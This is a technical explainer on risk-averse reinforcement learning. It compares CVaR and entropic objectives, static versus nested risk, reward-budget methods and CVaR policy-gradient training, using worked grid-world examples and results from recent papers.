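A penalty can reproduce CVaR more generally if its size may depend on what has already happened. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, turn the CVaR problem into a risk-neutral one with a different reward. Without discounting, their construction works like a spending budget. The agent starts with a budget z and subtracts each cost from it. If r is the ordinary reward for an action, the new reward is:

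r̃ = max(−z, 0) − max(−(r + z), 0)

When all rewards are negative or zero, only penalties beyond the budget count, and they count in full. With a budget of 13, the counted penalty on the middle route is 0 for an ordinary walk and 50 for a walk that hits the hazard. On the edge route, it is 47 for a walk that hits the hazard, because that walk is three steps shorter.

Each α has its own best starting budget, which the agent finds in a separate search. The same hazard can therefore carry no penalty early in a walk and its full penalty later, so a designer cannot assign it a fixed penalty on the map in advance, and the agent has to keep track of its past reward.

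No single fixed penalty reproduces the entropic objective's scores, even on the three simple routes. At β = 0.061, a risk-neutral agent would need a hazard penalty of about 228 to give the edge route the same score as the entropic objective does, and about 300 for the middle route. The implied penalty is smaller when the hazard is more likely because the objective takes a logarithm. A suitable fixed penalty can still lead to the same choice among these routes.

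### When extreme caution brings the agent back to the edge

With the detour blocked, the agent must choose between the edge and middle routes, and it can hit the hazard on either. As α falls, a CVaR agent again switches from the edge route to the middle route at α = 2/3. The edge route's score stops falling at −60, once every walk in the worst fraction α hits the hazard, while the middle route's score keeps falling towards −63. The two scores are equal again at α ≈ 0.0106, and below that the agent returns to the edge route.

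This happens because the agent now considers only the worst 1% of walks, and nearly all of those hit the hazard whichever route it takes. The edge route saves three steps, so it is the better choice under the agent's objective, even though the agent hits the hazard five times as often there as on the middle route.

The entropic agent also returns to the edge route, at β ≈ 0.54. A risk-neutral agent with a growing penalty never does, because the penalty always multiplies the probability of a hit. At α = 0.0106 the corresponding penalty is about 4,700, which would give the edge route a score of about −245 and the middle route about −60. The variance agent also stays on the middle route, which has the smaller variance.

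Lowering α or raising β therefore does not always make the agent safer, even when it knows every probability exactly. The original example does not show this problem because the detour is better than both other routes at these extreme settings. When every route carries some risk, an experimenter needs to check the hazard rate itself at very cautious settings.

### Finding the switching points in a larger problem

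On a real grid the agent chooses an action in every cell, so the number of possible policies is enormous. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove that only finitely many of them are optimal as β varies, provided the agent knows all the probabilities and has a fixed number of steps. Each of these policies is optimal on one interval of β or on several separate intervals. With the detour blocked, for example, the edge route is optimal when β is below 0.017 and again when it is above 0.54.

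Breakpoints are the values of the risk parameter at which the best policy changes. In a problem with randomly generated rewards and probabilities, each breakpoint almost surely changes the best action in only one state at one time step. The effect depends on where that state is. In the three-route example, it is the fork at the start, so changing one action changes the whole route. A change in a cell that the agent seldom visits would hardly affect the average reward or the number of hazard entries. In a large grid, these two measures can therefore change by small amounts at many breakpoints and by large amounts at a few.

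*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) starts from the idea that in many tasks an agent needs to act cautiously only in some states, such as those near risky regions, and can behave like a risk-neutral agent elsewhere. In a building with one dangerous stairwell, for example, caution would change the agent's path near the stairs but not through the other rooms.

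Calculating a breakpoint exactly is harder than the small example suggests. To compare the edge and middle routes under the entropic objective, write y for exp(β). The two routes score the same when:

0.01y⁶³ − 0.05y⁶⁰ + 0.99y¹³ − 0.95y¹⁰ = 0

This equation has three positive solutions. One is y = 1, which corresponds to β = 0. It is not a switching point, because every exponential equals 1 there regardless of the average returns. The other two solutions correspond to β ≈ 0.017 and β ≈ 0.54.

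A computer solves this equation easily, but Marthe and colleagues argue that the exact approach is impractical for larger problems. Even if we know the best policy at two values of β, a third policy may be best somewhere between them. Checking every policy would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and time steps. Converting the equations into polynomials also magnifies rounding errors when the solutions are turned back into values of β.

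The DOLFIN algorithm finds the breakpoints, the values of the risk parameter β at which the best action changes, to a chosen accuracy. It works backwards from the last time step and stores the distribution of future returns for each state. At a given β, it measures the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. A large gap guarantees that the best action stays the same over a certain range of β, which the algorithm can then skip. Near a breakpoint the gap shrinks, and the algorithm moves in small fixed steps until the best action changes. In a test with two actions, it needed 22 evaluations, while an evenly spaced search with the same accuracy would have needed 800.

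The number of breakpoints is usually far below the theoretical limit. Marthe and colleagues generated random problems with a single decision and searched for breakpoints with β between −15 and 15, a range that includes risk-seeking agents. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 50 raised the average number of breakpoints only from 1.25 to 2.36. Problems with a sequence of decisions have more breakpoints. In a stock-control task with ten time steps, the algorithm found 20 different optimal policies.

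Another experiment uses a cliff grid where the agent has 15 steps to reach the goal. Falling gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the goal gives between 0.5 and 1, with more for arriving early. With β = 5, the agent takes a long path away from the cliff. With β = 10, it stays away from the cliff and no longer tries to reach the goal.

A rough calculation shows why the agent gives up. Suppose staying away gives a certain return of 0, and trying for the goal gives 0.5 on success and −0.5 after a fall. At β = 5 the agent accepts a chance of falling of up to about 7.6%, but at β = 10 it accepts only about 0.7%. On a slippery grid, the last stretch to the goal can easily be more dangerous than that. The agent can't give up in the three-route example because every route leads to the goal, but many real tasks allow it to do nothing.

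The gain in safety on this grid was modest. The risk-neutral policy fell in 4.50% of episodes, and the safest of the policies that are optimal for some β fell in 3.72%, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. The start is probably next to the cliff, as in the standard version of the grid, so even the most careful agent can fall on its first moves. The paper gives the chance of a random move as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is unclear which value produced these results.

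### The crater grid

Muni and colleagues tested their CVaR method on a grid of four rows and five columns, where a robot must cross rough ground with a crater. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater cell. The robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips, usually sideways. The discount factor is 0.9.

The experiment compared two ways of finding a policy. Value iteration calculates the policy from the known probabilities of the grid, while Q-learning learns it from experience, here over 75,000 training episodes. Each method covered 5,000 starting budgets at once, so one run produced policies for every α. The experiment repeated both methods with 10 random seeds and tested values of α from 0.01 to 1, with 10,000 walks for each resulting policy.

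As α fell, the worst returns became less common and the robot entered the crater less often. Somewhere between α = 0.6 and α = 0.5, it began to prefer a longer route over the corridor along the bottom of the grid. This is the same kind of switch as in the three-route example, but here the agent also had to learn the route.

The count of crater entries discounted later ones, so an entry after five steps counted for 59% of an immediate one. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from entering the crater later instead of less often. The change of route makes a real reduction in entries likely, but an undiscounted count would have shown whether there was one.

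Value iteration and Q-learning agreed closely at most values of α. They differed most around the switch, where the Q-learning results also varied more between runs. This is expected when two routes have nearly the same score, because a small error in the estimates can reverse the choice.

The three-route example illustrates how small that error can be. At α = 0.6, the middle route scores only 0.33 higher than the edge route. An agent that estimated the edge route's 5% hazard rate from 1,000 walks would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, which changes the edge route's score by about 0.57. Two agents with the same α and the same amount of experience could therefore easily settle on different routes.

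## Why the same parameter can give different paths

Two agents that know every probability exactly and use the same α can still take different routes, because α does not specify when to apply CVaR. One agent may apply it once, at the start of an episode, while the other applies it again at every decision.

### Static, fixed and nested risk

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three kinds of agent. A static agent, which they call precommitted, applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode, and keeps to the plan with the highest score. A fixed agent applies CVaR again in every state it reaches, always with the same α, to the return still to come. A nested agent works backwards from the end. It calculates the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as if it were a reward, applies CVaR to that one step earlier, and continues until it reaches the start.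 If V(s) is the score of state s, r the reward for an action and s′ the next state, the nested agent solves:

V(s) = max over actions of { r + γ CVaR(α)[V(s′)] }

This is the usual planning equation for a Markov decision process with CVaR in place of the average. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived equations of this type for a class of risk measures.

At α = 1 all three agents maximise the average return, and as α approaches 0 all three consider only the worst case. They can differ at the settings in between, as a small decision tree from Gagne and Dayan shows for α = 0.1.

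The agent starts in state A. Going left always gives −4. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. In B, going right always gives 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

If the agent goes right at A, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach B. The CVaR of the whole episode is therefore the average return from B, which is 0.7 if the agent goes left there and 0 if it goes right. The best plan from A is to go right, then go left if the agent reaches B.

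A fixed agent abandons this plan at B. There it looks at the worst tenth of what can still happen, which is the −2, so it prefers the certain 0. The static agent goes left as planned. Gagne and Dayan describe the static agent as adjusting α along the way. Because the episodes that reach B make up the entire worst tenth, α rises from 0.1 to 1 there, and the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral. In general, bad luck makes a static agent less cautious for the rest of the episode, and good luck makes it more cautious.

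The nested agent makes the same choices as the fixed agent in this tree, but their choices differ when a remote danger is added. In a second version of the tree, each action in B also has a 10% chance of leading to a state D. From D there is a 10% chance of reaching a state E, and from E a 10% chance of a return of −5. All other paths through D and E return 0. An agent that goes right at A has a one in 10,000 chance of a return of −5.

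For the nested agent, the bad branch makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes at every stage, so the −5 passes back unchanged from E to D, to B and to A. Going right at A therefore scores −5, and the agent takes the certain −4 instead. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this compounding of bad outcomes at every step as a drawback of the nested approach. A static agent still scores the plan of going right at both A and B at −0.005.

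### Time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it later carries out the plan it made earlier. The static and nested agents are time-consistent, but the fixed agent departs from its plan at B.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use a stricter definition, based on scores rather than choices. If two plans give the same reward now, and one scores at least as well as the other from the next step on, whatever happens, then that plan must also score at least as well now. Under a few basic conditions, only nested measures satisfy this requirement.

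Static CVaR violates it in the first tree. The two plans that go right at A differ only in B, where going right scores 0 and going left scores −2 at α = 0.1. Yet when scored from A, the plan that goes left in B scores higher. The static agent keeps to its plan only because it does not reset α to 0.1 when it reaches B. Gagne and Dayan therefore count static CVaR as time-consistent, while Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, lists a possible loss of consistency as the disadvantage of static measures.

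Delage says static measures have the advantage of being easy to interpret, while nested measures can be hard to interpret. Anyone with a record of returns can check the static score by averaging the worst tenth of episodes. The nested agent's −5 in the second tree does not correspond to any such average.

Without discounting, static and nested agents that use the entropic objective with the same β make the same choices. The exponential of a sum is a product, so rewards already received multiply every option's exponential average by the same factor and cannot change the ranking. With discounting, a static agent's effective β shrinks to γ times its previous value at every step, so its best action can depend on the time as well as the state.

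### The lava-pit grid

Gagne and Dayan also compared the three agents on a grid with a lava pit below it. The agent starts in the top left corner and chooses to move left or right at each step. It gets +3 for leaving the grid on the right (the goal side), −2 for leaving on the left (which counts as quitting), and −15 for falling off the bottom. Either move can slip downwards, but a move to the right is twice as likely to slip.

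At α = 0.18, the three agents behave differently. The static agent heads for the goal from every cell, even in the bottom row, where one more slip ends in the pit. The fixed agent also sets out for the goal, but turns back towards the left after a slip knocks it off course. The nested agent quits at the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the agents either all pursue the goal or all quit.

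The static agent does take the pit into account. If it started in the bottom row with α = 0.18, it would head left. But when it gets there from the top, it has already been unlucky, and its adjusted α is higher. Turning back in those episodes would lower the CVaR of the whole plan.

Gagne and Dayan calculated the static policy with a planning method that can miss the best policy, as Hau, Delage and colleagues later showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The true static policy on this grid may therefore differ from theirs in some cells. The first tree is small enough to check by hand, and it shows the same tendency to press on after bad luck.

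The experiment did not measure near misses, but the policies suggest where they would occur. The nested agent quits from the corner furthest from the goal and the pit, so it would seldom come close to the lava. Nearly all of the static agent's near misses would follow an earlier slip. The fixed agent would also have some, because its route back can run beside the pit. Turning back halves the chance of a slip at each step, but if the left exit is further away than the goal, the agent spends more steps near the pit than it would if it continued.

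In normal operation, the static agent would walk along the pit from a cell in the bottom row. A tester who placed it in that same cell with its α reset to 0.18 would see it turn back, and might wrongly conclude that it always retreats from the pit.

A second grid, from Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), shows the effect of good luck. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is on the right and the pit runs along the bottom row. When all three agents are given the same α, the nested agent goes straight up to the top, across and back down. The static agent takes a riskier route at first and keeps further from the pit later, because each step it survives lowers its adjusted α. The fixed agent is less cautious than the nested one and does not become more careful towards the end. On this grid, most of a static agent's near misses should come early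 in the episode, and its average clearance would not show this change.

### Why neither form is always more cautious

The nested agent was the most cautious in both grids, but a different kind of danger reverses the order. How the agents rank in caution depends on whether a disaster takes several slips in a row or can follow from any one of many slips.

Suppose a disaster carries a penalty of L and happens only if the agent slips k times in a row, each time with probability q. Its true probability is qᵏ. A static agent averages over the worst fraction α of episodes. Disasters make up qᵏ/α of that fraction, so the score is −L × qᵏ/α.

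The nested agent works backward from the last slip, where a disaster makes up q/α of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so the score is −L × q/α. One slip earlier, the agent faces that score with probability q, and CVaR multiplies it by q/α again. Over k slips, the score becomes −L × (q/α)ᵏ. The nested agent therefore treats the disaster as having probability (q/α)ᵏ, while the static agent uses qᵏ/α. Both q/α and qᵏ/α are capped at 1.

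With q = α = 0.1 and k = 3, the true probability is 0.001. The static agent treats it as 0.01 and the nested agent as 1. If the disaster carries a penalty of 50 and each step a penalty of 1, the nested agent would accept a safe detour of up to 50 extra steps, while the static agent would not accept even one. For disasters of this kind, the nested agent is always at least as cautious as the static agent.

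Suppose the agent takes ten steps beside the pit. Each step has a 1% chance of a fall, after which there is no further danger. The true probability of a fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. At α = 0.1, the static agent multiplies this by ten and gets 0.96. The nested agent multiplies the chance at each step by ten, which gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The static agent would now accept a detour of up to 47 extra steps, and the nested agent only 32.

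| Danger at α = 0.1 | True probability | Static agent | Nested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three slips in a row, 10% each | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Any one of ten slips, 1% each | 0.096 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The adjusted α explains the second row. The nested agent treats every step as having a 10% chance of a fall. The static agent also begins at 10%, but each step it survives lowers its α, so by the tenth step it treats the chance as about 68%. Gagne and Dayan found the same pattern for a constant 5% hazard. Starting from α = 0.3, the static agent's α fell to 0.26 and then 0.22, while a nested agent with constant α multiplies the hazard by the same 1/α at every step.

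These results suggest that nested and static agents behave differently near a hazard. A nested agent may stay several rows away from a pit that it could only fall into after a run of slips, so it has a large clearance and few near misses. A static agent has little reason to avoid passing at that distance, but it will give up more reward than a nested agent would to avoid a long walk along the edge.

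The number of steps can matter even when no step is disastrous. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each stage gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so four stages give 3.2 on average. At α = 0.1, the static score for four stages is about 0.88, but the nested score is −4, the return from losing all four times. Adding more stages raises the static score and lowers the nested one.

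### Why a static agent needs a memory

A risk-neutral agent can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to every option. A static CVaR agent has to account for them, because its score depends on shortfalls below the threshold c, and its past losses affect how much more it can lose before falling below c.

Suppose the threshold is −20 and the agent comes to a fork. On the safe path it will lose another 12. On a short cut past a hazard it will lose another 4, with a 10% chance of losing a further 50. If the agent has lost 5 so far, the safe path keeps it above the threshold, while the short cut has an average shortfall of 3.9. If it has lost 15, the safe path leads to a certain shortfall of 7 and the short cut to an average of 4.9. The agent therefore passes the hazard at the same fork only if the earlier part of the episode went badly.

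In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that the agent doesn't have to remember its entire history. It needs only its current state and the reward budget z described earlier, the amount it can still lose before it falls below the threshold. The budget starts at −c, and with discounting the update after each reward r is:

z′ = (z + r) / γ

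The agent divides its remaining budget by γ because discounting makes later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 13 becomes (13 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 13.3 after a cost of 1.

Once the budget is part of the state, the agent faces an ordinary risk-neutral problem for each starting threshold. Bäuerle and Ott call the practical calculation "quite hard", because each threshold tried requires a full solution and the search for the best one can have several local optima. They also point out that an agent that chooses a threshold instead of α, and updates it as above, is time-consistent by its own criterion.

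In a test of the method, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake. At α = 0.877 the gambler stakes everything in every round and ends with either 160 or nothing. At α = 0.025 the gambler never bets and keeps the 5.

The 2011 version has two practical faults. The reward arrives only at the end, as the final shortfall, and the repeated updates are guaranteed to converge to the right values only if they start from a restricted class of unbounded estimates. If the starting estimates are bounded, as they usually are in a program, the updates converge to zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance. In 2026, Muni and colleagues corrected both faults with the step-by-step reward that turns CVaR into a risk-neutral problem. With this reward, the updates converge to the right values from any bounded estimate.

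Muni and colleagues also show that budgets beyond a certain size make no difference, so a finite grid of budgets is enough. They guarantee that the error in the CVaR score is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α. With γ = 0.9 and a spacing of 0.04, this bound is 0.36 at α = 1 but 36 at α = 0.01. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a very cautious agent needs a finer grid for the same guarantee.

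The larger state does not necessarily require more experience, because after one move the agent can calculate how that move would have changed every possible budget and update all the corresponding estimates at once. In this way, a single run on the crater grid produced policies for every α.

A related approach tracks the reward accumulated so far while calculating whole return distributions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that this approach can come within a chosen error of the best static CVaR.

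### What common quantile-based agents optimise

Most agents that learn quantiles, including implicit quantile networks, have no reward budget and use the fixed form of CVaR. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that such an agent can settle on a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

In the second tree, for example, the fixed agent goes right at A, because the remote −5 hardly affects the distribution there, and goes right again at B. The best static plan is to go left at B, and the best nested plan is to take the certain −4 at the start.

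*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related problem during training. An agent's estimate for an action assumes certain later actions, so it becomes wrong when the agent changes them. In one of the paper's tests, the simple quantile-based rule produced a noisy and apparently meaningless policy, with worse returns than a baseline that adjusted the policy directly to raise CVaR. A corrected version only matched the baseline.

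Lim and Malik's own correction adds a tracking variable that serves as the budget. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* notes that the best CVaR policy is stable under the new rule, but that the rule's behaviour is generally unknown for suboptimal policies. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), the correction also focuses on the special case where some optimal policy needs no memory.

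A quantile-based agent can still be cautious in practice, but its α does not refer to the worst fraction of episodes. A developer who cares about the worst tenth of episodes therefore has to measure the average return of those episodes directly.

### A popular method that can overestimate safety

A 2015 method by Chow and colleagues tracks α instead of a reward budget, which looks attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1, while a budget can be any number. The method divides the weight on bad outcomes among the possible next states, adjusts α in each, and picks the best action there. Many later algorithms use the same approach, and Gagne and Dayan used it for the static agent on the lava-pit grid.

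Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail however finely it divides the range of α. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode begins in one of two states with equal probability. In one state the agent receives 10. In the other it chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The worst half of episodes averages 0 if the agent takes the guaranteed 0 and −14 if it gambles. The best achievable average is therefore 0, but the method calculates 4.

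The error comes from the order of the decisions. CVaR works as if an opponent shifted weight towards bad outcomes after the agent had committed to a policy. In the 2015 method, the opponent first divides the weight between the two states, and the agent then chooses its action knowing the division. The opponent's best division puts 60% of the weight on the state where the agent has a choice. Both actions are then worth 0 there, and the other state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. Because the two actions tie, the method gives the agent no reason to avoid the gamble.

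The same division of weight is correct for scoring a policy that does not change with the adjusted α, but the failure arises when the method also has to find the best policy. Hau and colleagues note that methods with a reward budget do not have this problem.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) examined policies that choose actions according to the state and the adjusted α. They proved that the calculated score of such a policy is never below its true CVaR, so any error in the score makes the policy look safer than it is.

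They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. That limit does not apply to policies that depend on the reward budget.

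## How the risk parameter changes the course of learning

A reward curve plots the average return of recent episodes against training time. Only a risk-neutral agent is trained to raise this average, so a risk-averse agent's curve can fall while learning goes well. In the three-route example, an agent with α = 0.1 might start on the edge route, move to the middle route and end on the detour. Its CVaR rises from −35 to −18 and then to −16, but its average return falls from −12.5 to −13.5 and then to −16. Someone watching only the reward curve might think training had failed and stop the run.

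A low or falling curve can also have causes unrelated to the objective. The agent's exploration may be reducing its reward, or learning may have stopped.

### Caution that comes from exploration

On the cliff grid from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, random exploration is enough to make Sarsa take a detour, without any risk parameter. The same exploration opens a large gap between the reward curves of Sarsa and Q-learning. If moves never slip and one action in ten is random throughout training, an agent that otherwise follows the edge averages about −52 per walk by a rough calculation, with about one fall for every three walks. An agent that follows the top row averages about −22. With exploration off, the edge does better, returning −13 compared with −17 for the top row.

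During training, Q-learning looks much worse than Sarsa, even though it has found the better route for an agent that no longer explores. To separate the effect of a risk parameter from the effect of exploration, an experimenter has to compare the algorithm with its own risk-neutral setting, keeping the amount of exploration the same.

A designer can also choose whether exploration counts as risk. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, describe two versions of nested risk for an agent that acts partly at random. The first applies the risk measure to both the agent's random actions and the environment. With α = 0.1, a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff by accident then counts as 25%, which exaggerates Sarsa's detour. The second averages over the agent's actions and applies the risk measure only to the environment. Luo and Delage use the second,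 partly because the first may discourage exploration.

### Learning from the worst few episodes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The standard version for CVaR runs N episodes, ranks them by return, and learns only from the worst αN:

update = (1/αN) × sum over the worst αN episodes of (Gᵢ − q) × ∇ log P(actions in episode i)

Here Gᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the α-quantile of the batch, the best return among the episodes kept. The gradient term ∇ log P is the direction that would make the episode's actions more likely. Since Gᵢ − q is never positive, the method never reinforces a success directly. It moves the policy away from the actions taken in episodes with returns below q, and the lower the return, the stronger the effect.

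With N = 50 and α = 0.1, five episodes are selected, but the best of them has a return of exactly q, so only four affect the update. With N = 20, only one episode affects it.

Such small samples make learning erratic. Suppose the agent has settled on the middle route of the three-route example, where it hits the hazard in 1% of walks. About 60% of batches of 50 walks contain no hit. Every walk in those batches returns −13, so the update is zero. In most of the other batches, a single walk that hits the hazard supplies the entire update. The training curve is therefore likely to have long flat stretches and sudden jumps.

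The update can also become zero and stay there. Many tasks give a fixed penalty per step and stop the episode at a time limit, so every episode that reaches the limit has the same low return. If clearly more than a fraction α of episodes end this way, q almost always equals that return, and every difference Gᵢ − q in the update is zero. The policy then doesn't change, so the next batch is much the same.

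*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the chance of escape. If a share b of episodes have the same lowest return, and b is greater than α, the chance that q rises above that return at any point in n updates is at most:

n × exp(−2N(b − α)²)

For b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the chance that any batch contains fewer than 20 wandering episodes is less than one in ten million, even over a million updates. Larger batches do not help, because the share of wandering episodes in each batch stays closer to its true value. With small batches, the agent can escape by luck. For N = 50, α = 0.1 and the same b, about one batch in 500 contains fewer than five wandering episodes.

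### How an agent found a detour and lost it

The same paper tested the method in an 8×8 guarded maze. Reaching the target earned 16 points, and each step deducted 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path crossed a zone where a guard was present in 20% of episodes and took a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing the zone therefore lost 6.4 points on average, less than the extra steps on the long path, so the short path had the better average return. The long path had the better CVaR at α = 0.05. Each update sampled 400 episodes and used only the worst 20.

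At the start, the agent reached the target by the short path in about 70% of training episodes and by the long path in about 10%. It soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of episodes in which it reached the target by the long path rose to about half by around the 15th update. None of these long-path successes was among the worst 20 episodes in a batch. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all ended without reaching the guard or the target. They all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

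The policy still drifted for a while because the optimiser, Adam, carries over part of its previous updates, which had pushed the agent towards wandering. By the 30th update, the agent had stopped taking the detour, and in about 90% of episodes it reached neither the guard nor the target.

The agent's objective, CVaR, improved even as the agent gave up on the target. In the early batches, about 14% of episodes met a guard, and the largest payments, those in the worst 5% of episodes, averaged about 65, so the CVaR must have been around −60. Wandering guarantees a return of −32. The CVaR therefore improved by nearly half and then levelled off, which could easily be mistaken for successful convergence.

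### Lowering α gradually

One remedy is to start close to risk-neutral, so that the agent learns from good episodes before it concentrates on bad ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* used this schedule, where m is the current update and M the total number of updates:

αₘ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / 0.8M)

In the guarded maze, the agent trained for 250 updates with a target of α = 0.05. It learned from the worst 52.5% of episodes at update 100 and the worst 5% starting at update 200.

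With the schedule alone, the agent ended up on the short path. It learned that path while αₘ was high, because the short path has the better average return. By the time αₘ was low enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent had stopped trying the long one. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy led to the short path for the same reason.

The successful method, CeSoR, also sampled guards and high payments more often than they would normally occur, and partly corrected for this by giving those episodes less weight. Over-sampling without the schedule failed in the same way as the standard method, but combining the two led the agent to the long path. Once the agent avoided the guard, payments no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually returned to the original conditions. The method needs some control over the training environment, which is usually possible in a simulator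 but usually not on a real road or in a real building.

If α falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first 800 of 1,000 updates in the three-route example, it reaches the switching points of 2/3 and 1/6 near updates 296 and 741. If the agent keeps up with its changing objective, its average return drops by 1 at the first point and by 2.5 at the second. The agent can make the second switch only if it still tries the detour occasionally after more than 700 updates in which another route scored better.

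The training score can also fall without any change in behaviour. If an agent kept taking the edge route throughout this schedule, its score would drop from −12.5 to −35 only because αₘ was falling. Plotting CVaR at the final α avoids this problem.

### Ways to use every episode

Later methods try to learn from all the episodes without controlling the environment. Several tests use a smaller, six-by-six maze with a penalty of 1 per step, a reward of 10 at the goal and a limit of 100 steps. The short path crosses a cell whose reward averages −1 with a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, crossing that cell lowers CVaR by about 53, while the detour lowers the average return only slightly, so the objective strongly favours the detour. The standard CVaR gradient still failed to learn a reasonable policy, both with 50 episodes per update in 2024 and with 20 in 2026. It failed because of the learning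 signal, since many early episodes run out of time and return −100.

**Mixed policies.** In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, the agent combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s)

Here πⁿ is the risk-neutral policy, π′ is the adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains both π′ and w. Because the risk-neutral policy often reaches the goal, the worst returns are no longer all the same. After training in the maze, w was high only around the start, where the safe route splits from the short one.

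The experimenters made this test easier by giving the agent a finished risk-neutral policy. In harder tasks, the agent had to learn one from its stored episodes. When they inserted a pre-trained neural network instead, the resulting cautious policy was often suboptimal.

Mead and colleagues proposed return capping in 2025, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes and tests it. The agent maximises its average return, with any return above a cap c counted as c. Without discounting, its step-by-step reward matches that of Muni and colleagues with a starting budget of −c. Every episode now contributes, and reaching the goal earns credit up to the cap.

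The ideal cap is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy, but the agent normally doesn't know this value in advance. In the maze it is 0, the return of the long path. Any return above 0 from a lucky draw in the noisy cell counts as 0, so the capped average of the short path is only about −10. With the ideal cap, the agent's returns were high, but it did not settle on the long path in every training run.

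**Quantile gradients.** CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so Luo and Delage's method combines the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for those quantiles. The target stays the same, but the agent can learn the quantiles from every step of every episode, including good walks.

In the maze, Luo and Delage gave the quantile updates and the ordinary CVaR gradient equal weight, with α = 0.1, 20 episodes per update and 10 training runs. The agent quickly settled on the long path. A competing method, which predicts whether an episode will end among the worst and reweights its rewards accordingly, gained reward at first and then failed. In the harder tasks, Luo and Delage reduced the weight of the quantile updates to zero during training, leaving only the ordinary CVaR gradient for the final stage. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

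**Actor-critics for nested risk.** The methods above target static CVaR. Luo and Delage instead train an actor-critic for nested risk, also called dynamic risk. An actor-critic learns a policy and estimates of action values together. Theirs can reuse stored steps from earlier policies, whereas the standard CVaR gradient needs fresh episodes for every update.

One version uses expectiles, which are averages that weight the outcomes below them differently from those above. A level of 0.5 gives the plain average, and lower levels are more cautious. The update is the same as Mihatsch and Neuneier's, with κ equal to 1 minus twice the level. At the level of 0.05 used in the grid tests, κ is 0.9, and a bad surprise moves the estimate 19 times as far as a good one of the same size.

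The CVaR version keeps two estimates for each action, a quantile q and a CVaR value. A sampled outcome above q moves the CVaR value towards q, and one below q moves it towards q minus 1/α times the shortfall. With α = 0.1, each shortfall is multiplied by ten, but only about a tenth of the samples fall below q, so the estimate is noisy.

Luo and Delage tested these agents in a version of the small maze and on a slippery cliff grid. On the grid, a sideways move along the edge had a 20% chance of sliding into the cliff, which brought a penalty of 100 and ended the episode. On part of the next row, a sideways move had a 10% chance of sliding down to the edge. The risk-neutral route followed that next row, and the cautious route was longer. At regular points in training, Luo and Delage sampled ten walks and counted how many took the cautious route.

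Both actor-critics learned the cautious route in both tasks. An older expectile method, which cannot reuse old steps, also learned it, but more slowly. On the cliff grid, though, the share of walks on the cautious route does not measure how many falls the agents avoided, because upward moves never slid and an agent that slipped from the middle row could climb back safely.

### What strong risk aversion costs in samples

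The standard CVaR gradient uses only the worst fraction α of its episodes, so at α = 0.01 it discards 99% of them. If a simulator could produce only those worst episodes, the variance of the update would fall to at most α times its original value, which would make up for the discarded episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for exact sampling, but a real sampler achieves only part of the reduction.

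Mortensen and Talebi derive more general bounds for nested risk. They assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that this number of samples is enough:

S × A × u(−H)² / (d² (1 − γ)⁴)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, d is the acceptable error in the policy's value, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the largest possible return. The utility function u defines the risk measure.

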